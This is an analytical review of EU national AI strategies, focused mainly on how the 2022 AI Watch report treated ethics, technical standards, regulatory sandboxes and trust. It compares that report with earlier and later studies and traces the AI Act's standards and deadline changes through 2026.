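The OECD's 2025 study of the Coordinated Plan is the best later check on these policy areas, but it uses another set of categories. The study groups national measures under data, infrastructure, research, support for firms, and skills. It keeps five of the Review's seven sectors, including mobility, and leaves out robotics and law enforcement.

A Bulgarian government summary of the study, *Напредък в изпълнението на Координирания план за изкуствен интелект на Европейския съюз* (2025), reports that half of the Member States had centres of research excellence. That is 13 or 14 countries, compared with 17 in the main text of the 2022 edition and 12 in its summary. These figures do not reliably show whether such centres became more or less common, because the answer depends on which 2022 figure is used. The OECD may also have defined the centres differently, and its total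 leaves out Norway and Switzerland.

According to the same summary, 16 Member States were introducing AI services and automation in the public sector. In 2022, 25 countries had made the public sector a priority. The two groups of countries are not identical, but the gap suggests that a good number of governments had not yet turned the priority into working services. Earlier evidence of actual use came from the JRC's collection of cases, which grew from 230 in 2020 to more than 600 in 2022. Many of the first 230 were still pilots or tests, and part of the growth must reflect a longer search.

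The 2025 findings on skills and climate are close to those of 2022. In 2022, there were signs that teacher training was mostly general and that many governments mentioned climate without planning anything. Despite the high counts for both subjects that year, in 2025 few countries had AI programmes aimed specifically at teachers and students, and national AI policies only weakly integrated environmental and social concerns.

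The OECD also produced a second volume, which, according to The Living Library, moves from national strategies to the effects of AI in particular sectors. For its chapters on agriculture, health and mobility, the OECD interviewed people working in these fields and took comments from delegates to the Global Partnership on AI in June 2025. These interviews and comments are closer to evidence of how AI is used than any count of strategies.

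The EU has taken on a larger role in computing and data. CADE's *EU Commission reports progress on AI Continent Action Plan after first year* describes a newer Commission programme that has set up "AI factories" at European supercomputers. Larger facilities are being developed to give researchers and companies more computing power. The Commission has also introduced a Data Union Strategy to make data sharing easier and the rules clearer. A country's access to computing now depends partly on these shared facilities, which a comparison of national strategies would not cover.

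## What did the report say about ethics and regulation?

Jorge Ricart and colleagues wrote little about ethics. Their chapter on trust deals almost entirely with technical standards, which are agreed specifications for how to build, describe or check a product or process. The 2021 edition had described ethics committees, quality labels and national laws on AI, but the 2022 team counted none of these. In their summary, they still say that every national strategy has policies to ensure trust. This may well be true, but they did not collect the evidence to show it.

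### Ethics and law in the 2021 edition

In discussing regulation, Van Roy and colleagues reported that many governments had set up AI ethics committees or councils to give advice, monitor the use of AI, and offer training and codes of conduct. They did not count or name these bodies in their comparison.

Malta's Digital Innovation Authority had a scheme to certify that developers had built an AI system in an ethical, transparent and socially responsible way. Denmark and Germany had similar seals or labels, and the Czech Republic, Italy, Lithuania and Spain were considering them. Amsterdam and Helsinki kept registers of the algorithms they used. Denmark had also gone beyond voluntary schemes with a law on data ethics, which had applied to its largest companies since January 2021. A guide showed these companies how to cover data ethics in their annual reports.

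According to the 2021 summary, "most governments" were adopting new laws for AI, often for a single sector, but in the main text, countries were only "starting to develop" such laws. The main example was rules for self-driving vehicles, which enabled the technology at least as much as they restricted it. Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Germany, Lithuania and Spain had allowed companies to test these vehicles on public roads.

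Other laws dealt more directly with people's rights. Finland and Portugal were preparing rules on automated decisions, including who is liable for them. The Netherlands had put an EU directive on law enforcement into national law, including provisions on automated decisions by the police. Norway was working on changes to its health register law to settle how hospitals could use patient data and when patients had to consent.

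### A chapter on trust that is about standards

The 2022 chapter, "Develop a policy framework to ensure trust in AI systems", has one sentence on why trust matters and then covers standards. Its only table has a single column, for standardisation policy. The closest equivalent to the ethics bodies of 2021 is in another chapter, on how governments supervise their strategies. That chapter mentions, for example, Czech working groups on regulation and social impacts and a planned Polish task force on legal changes.

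Van Roy and colleagues included standards in their definition of regulation, but their comparison had no passage on them. The two editions therefore cover almost entirely different parts of the subject.

Jorge Ricart and colleagues could reasonably defend this choice, because they were following the 2021 Review, which left the main legal work on trust to the EU through the proposed AI Act. A government that expected a binding EU regulation had little reason to write its own general law on AI. Standards would also matter under the Act, because companies would use them to show compliance.

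But this defence is only partly convincing. The report added other subjects that the Review did not ask for, such as education and manufacturing as priority sectors. Its foreword lists "an appropriate ethical and legal framework" among the aims of European AI policy. Countries still had national ethics committees and certificates after the Commission proposed a law, and a column for each would have fitted the report's method. The team already had some of the material, since the reference list includes Malta's 2019 ethical framework for AI, but the note on Malta in the trust chapter covers only international cooperation and a shared definition of AI.

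### Twenty-four countries with standards policies

According to the main text, 24 countries had developed their own national policies on standards or had at least committed to doing so. The summary says "half of the countries", but refers more narrowly to national processes that governments had developed or were drafting. The report does not explain the difference.

The larger figure depends on a very low threshold. The notes to the table explain that a country could qualify merely by acknowledging that standardisation policy was important. The notes describe 23 countries, whose efforts vary a great deal:

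- **Denmark** supported the D-Seal, a voluntary label for companies that meet eight criteria on data governance, cybersecurity and AI. An independent private organisation runs it. Denmark had also secured the secretariat of a European group that was to identify which AI standards were needed.
- **Germany** had a full standardisation roadmap for AI, including ethical issues. Two standards bodies, DIN and DKE, wrote it with businesses and scientists and presented it in 2020. Specific standards projects were to follow.
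- **France** had a national strategy for AI standards. Its standards agency, AFNOR, was to bring more companies, including small ones, into the European and international bodies that write them.
- **Estonia** had a national standard for metadata (the information that describes a dataset) and a framework for data quality. It planned to apply them through both guidelines and binding law.

The notes for the Netherlands, Slovakia and Spain record only that these countries supported the EU's approach or would align with it. The table probably still gives them a mark, so the total of 24 probably includes governments with no standards policy of their own.

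Some entries have little to do with AI or trust. Those for Belgium, Estonia, Lithuania and Luxembourg concern data standards, which can make datasets easier to combine without making an AI system fairer. Finland's entry may rest on a misreading, because the phrase in its strategy, "pilot environments of an international standard", more naturally means test sites of international quality than a technical standard.

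### Who was waiting for the EU?

Jorge Ricart and colleagues wrote that "all countries" were waiting for the EU to define its standards under the AI Act. They named seven that had said so explicitly: the Czech Republic, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain.

This is hard to accept as a reading of the strategies, because six of the seven governments published theirs between May 2019 and December 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Only Italy's came later. The other six governments may have promised to follow EU standards in general, or officials may have mentioned the Act when they commented on the draft report. The note on the Czech Republic points to the first explanation, since it refers to the EU's existing cybersecurity law as well as to future standards.

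"All countries" is also too broad, given the report's own examples. The same chapter describes Denmark and Malta as "norms entrepreneurs", meaning they wanted to help shape European or international standards. Norway supported a national committee that followed the AI work of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Ireland had secured more than EUR 1 million in EU funding to recruit and train standards experts. These countries probably intended to adopt EU standards eventually, but they were not simply waiting for them.

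### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company can test a new product under adapted rules or with a regulator's guidance. Van Roy and colleagues had discussed sandboxes under the heading of regulation and found them "at an embryonic stage" in most countries. The 2022 edition covers them in its chapter on testing facilities instead and reports that 14 countries had or planned one. This is weak evidence of growth, because the count includes plans and covers "other related technologies" as well as AI.

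Governments gave two main reasons for setting up regulatory sandboxes. The first was legal certainty, since a company that tests its product under a regulator's supervision learns early whether it complies with the law. The second was to attract foreign investors, which was Estonia's aim for its Digital Testbed Framework. Van Roy and colleagues had mentioned that in Germany, tests in real conditions were also meant to help the government learn which rules needed changing.

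The schemes differ in what they relax and for whom. Malta opened its Technology Assurance Sandbox in May 2021 to help developers of AI, blockchain and other new technologies make their products meet recognised standards. Italy's Sperimentazione Italia authorises controlled experiments, and the government wanted to test 30% more AI products and services this way. Jorge Ricart and colleagues do not give the starting number, so the target is hard to judge.

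Norway committed to a sandbox for data protection law, the only one of these examples that centres on a law protecting individuals. Portugal created "Free Zones for Technology", physical areas where companies can test products in real or nearly real conditions under adapted rules. The responsible authorities support and monitor the tests. Spain's entry refers to a sandbox under a financial law and another in a planned law on sustainable mobility, neither specific to AI.

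The report's list of 14 countries is not entirely consistent with the surrounding text. The report gives Bulgaria's innovation laboratories as an example of sandboxes, but Bulgaria is not on the list. Belgium is represented only by Flanders, which the report mentions in addition to the 14.

### Human rights, policing and weapons

Most of the other ethical material is in a chapter on promoting the EU's vision of AI abroad. According to the chapter, 27 countries sought or planned international partnerships to attract talent, investment and research organisations, but only 16 linked AI to human rights, development policy or humanitarian affairs.

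The gap suggests that governments thought of international AI policy mainly in economic terms. It may understate how strongly they did, because a country could be counted among the 16 just for mentioning the subject. The category was also broad. Austria and Norway wanted to connect AI with international human rights law. Slovenia relied on a UNESCO research centre that works on the UN's development goals, and Germany supported AI policy in Africa. Slovakia wanted a larger role in an international committee's work on gender bias and algorithmic bias. None of this shows how a government protected people from harmful AI at home.

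Some notes in the report describe firmer positions. Spain was the first European country to launch a charter of digital rights, according to Jorge Ricart and colleagues. In 2018 the Belgian Chamber of Representatives passed a resolution supporting a preventive ban on fully automated weapons. France, by contrast, was the only EU country with a dedicated strategy on military AI. The report covers the Belgian and French positions in separate notes and does not compare them, although they show that the two neighbouring governments had very different concerns.

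Only Slovenia's strategy had a section on law enforcement, as part of a goal on using AI for public safety and cybersecurity. The Slovenian government linked this to the need for a clear ethical and legal framework, so that the public could trust the results. The report's summary again differs from the main text, referring to "a few countries" instead of one. The discussion omits the Dutch rules on automated police decisions, which Van Roy and colleagues had reported a year earlier.

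Jorge Ricart and colleagues note that the national strategies do not discuss police use of AI, but they do not ask why. One might expect strategies about trustworthy AI to cover it, since it can lead to people losing their liberty. Governments may have left the subject to interior ministries or to the coming EU law.

### The claim that every strategy ensures trust

The summary states that all national AI strategies have policies "to ensure trust in AI systems" and to raise awareness of AI's benefits and risks. Its examples are efforts to attract and keep international talent and foreign investors, awareness campaigns for citizens, and networks that encourage public dialogue on AI.

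Attracting investors is an economic policy. It doesn't make any AI system safer or fairer, though investors may prefer a country with trustworthy AI. The summary's examples seem to come from the table on international outreach, which has four columns: human rights and development, awareness campaigns, international organisations, and partnerships to attract talent and investment. The examples match the last three columns but leave out the one on human rights, which is the closest to trust in the usual sense.

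The counts do not support the word "all" either, since awareness campaigns existed or were planned in 22 countries, while 24 had a strategy. Some campaigns were closer to marketing than to public education about risk. Italy's was to promote "the benefits of AI products and services" to trade associations and innovation hubs, and Malta's was to teach public officials about the advantages of adopting AI. Bulgaria's, by contrast, were to cover mass surveillance, manipulation and disinformation as well as benefits.

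The underlying claim could still be right. Austria, Ireland and Italy all made trustworthy or rights-based AI an explicit aim of their new strategies, and the 2021 edition gives many examples from other countries. To test it, the report would have needed to record which strategies provided for an ethics body, a certificate, an impact assessment or a way for citizens to complain.

### An independent study of social good

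Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés (2022), in *Investing in AI for social good*, analysed 15 European national strategies to see whether governments had backed their promises about AI for social good with investment plans. They assumed that concrete investments are a meaningful sign of commitment, and warned that ethical principles remain "a sterile exercise" unless someone puts them into practice.

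They first listed relevant policies from EU documents. The list covers education, governance, cooperation among the groups affected, shared data and technical infrastructure, and useful innovation in public services and on social problems. Governance includes ethics guidelines, a legal framework and continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society. This is much closer to what most readers would call a policy on trust than a list that includes foreign investors.

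Foffano and colleagues found that governments set aside money for some socially useful purposes, especially education, but that the strategies undervalued other measures, such as dialogue among the groups affected and teaching other disciplines to science and engineering students. They saw concrete steps towards socially good AI but questioned how mature these efforts were, a noticeably less positive assessment than "on the right track".

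The 2022 AI Watch report contains some evidence on one of these neglected measures. Its skills table has a column on the humanities and social sciences, with entries such as Spain's plan for joint programmes that add the humanities to science and engineering. Foffano and colleagues looked for funding, while the AI Watch team accepted a commitment. Neither test is ideal for ethics. A search for funding will tend to miss a law or an ethics committee, which can matter a lot and cost very little.

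Foffano and colleagues also explain that a good purpose is not enough, citing research by Vinuesa and others which found that AI could help with 79% of the targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals but hinder 35% of them. When the AI Watch team counted climate priorities, it recorded what governments wanted AI to achieve, but not whether anyone had checked for harmful side effects. The team noted that only a few countries, such as Spain and France, planned to assess AI's impact on climate and energy.

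### What the AI Act changed

The AI Act, published in July 2024, replaced much of this variety with common obligations. It sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Two of the bans directly concern policing, on which the national strategies had offered little. One covers predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. The other, which has narrow exceptions, covers identifying people in public places in real time from their faces or other physical features. Eight of the prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, followed in December 2026.

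High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, remain legal but must meet detailed requirements. When the EU publishes a "harmonised" standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their systems meet the requirement.

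According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. Both bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Countries that had decided by early 2022 to wait for the EU were therefore still waiting for nearly all of the standards more than four years later.

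Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Sources disagree on when it was adopted. European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026, but the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text, bears the date 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main changes for the subjects in the 2022 report are these:

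| Requirement | Original deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards for high-risk AI | April 2025 | One published, others in development |
| At least one AI sandbox in each Member State | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

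General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any and referred companies to a code of practice instead. Following the code does not give companies the legal presumption of compliance that following harmonised standards would.

The AI Act has since made regulatory sandboxes, previously a national choice, a duty for EU Member States. The 2022 report listed 14 countries with sandboxes or plans for them, 13 of which were EU members. The other 14 Member States had to start without even a listed plan. Some of the 13 may not have had a head start either, because a sandbox for financial products or a test zone for new technology in general does not necessarily meet the Act's requirements for an AI sandbox.
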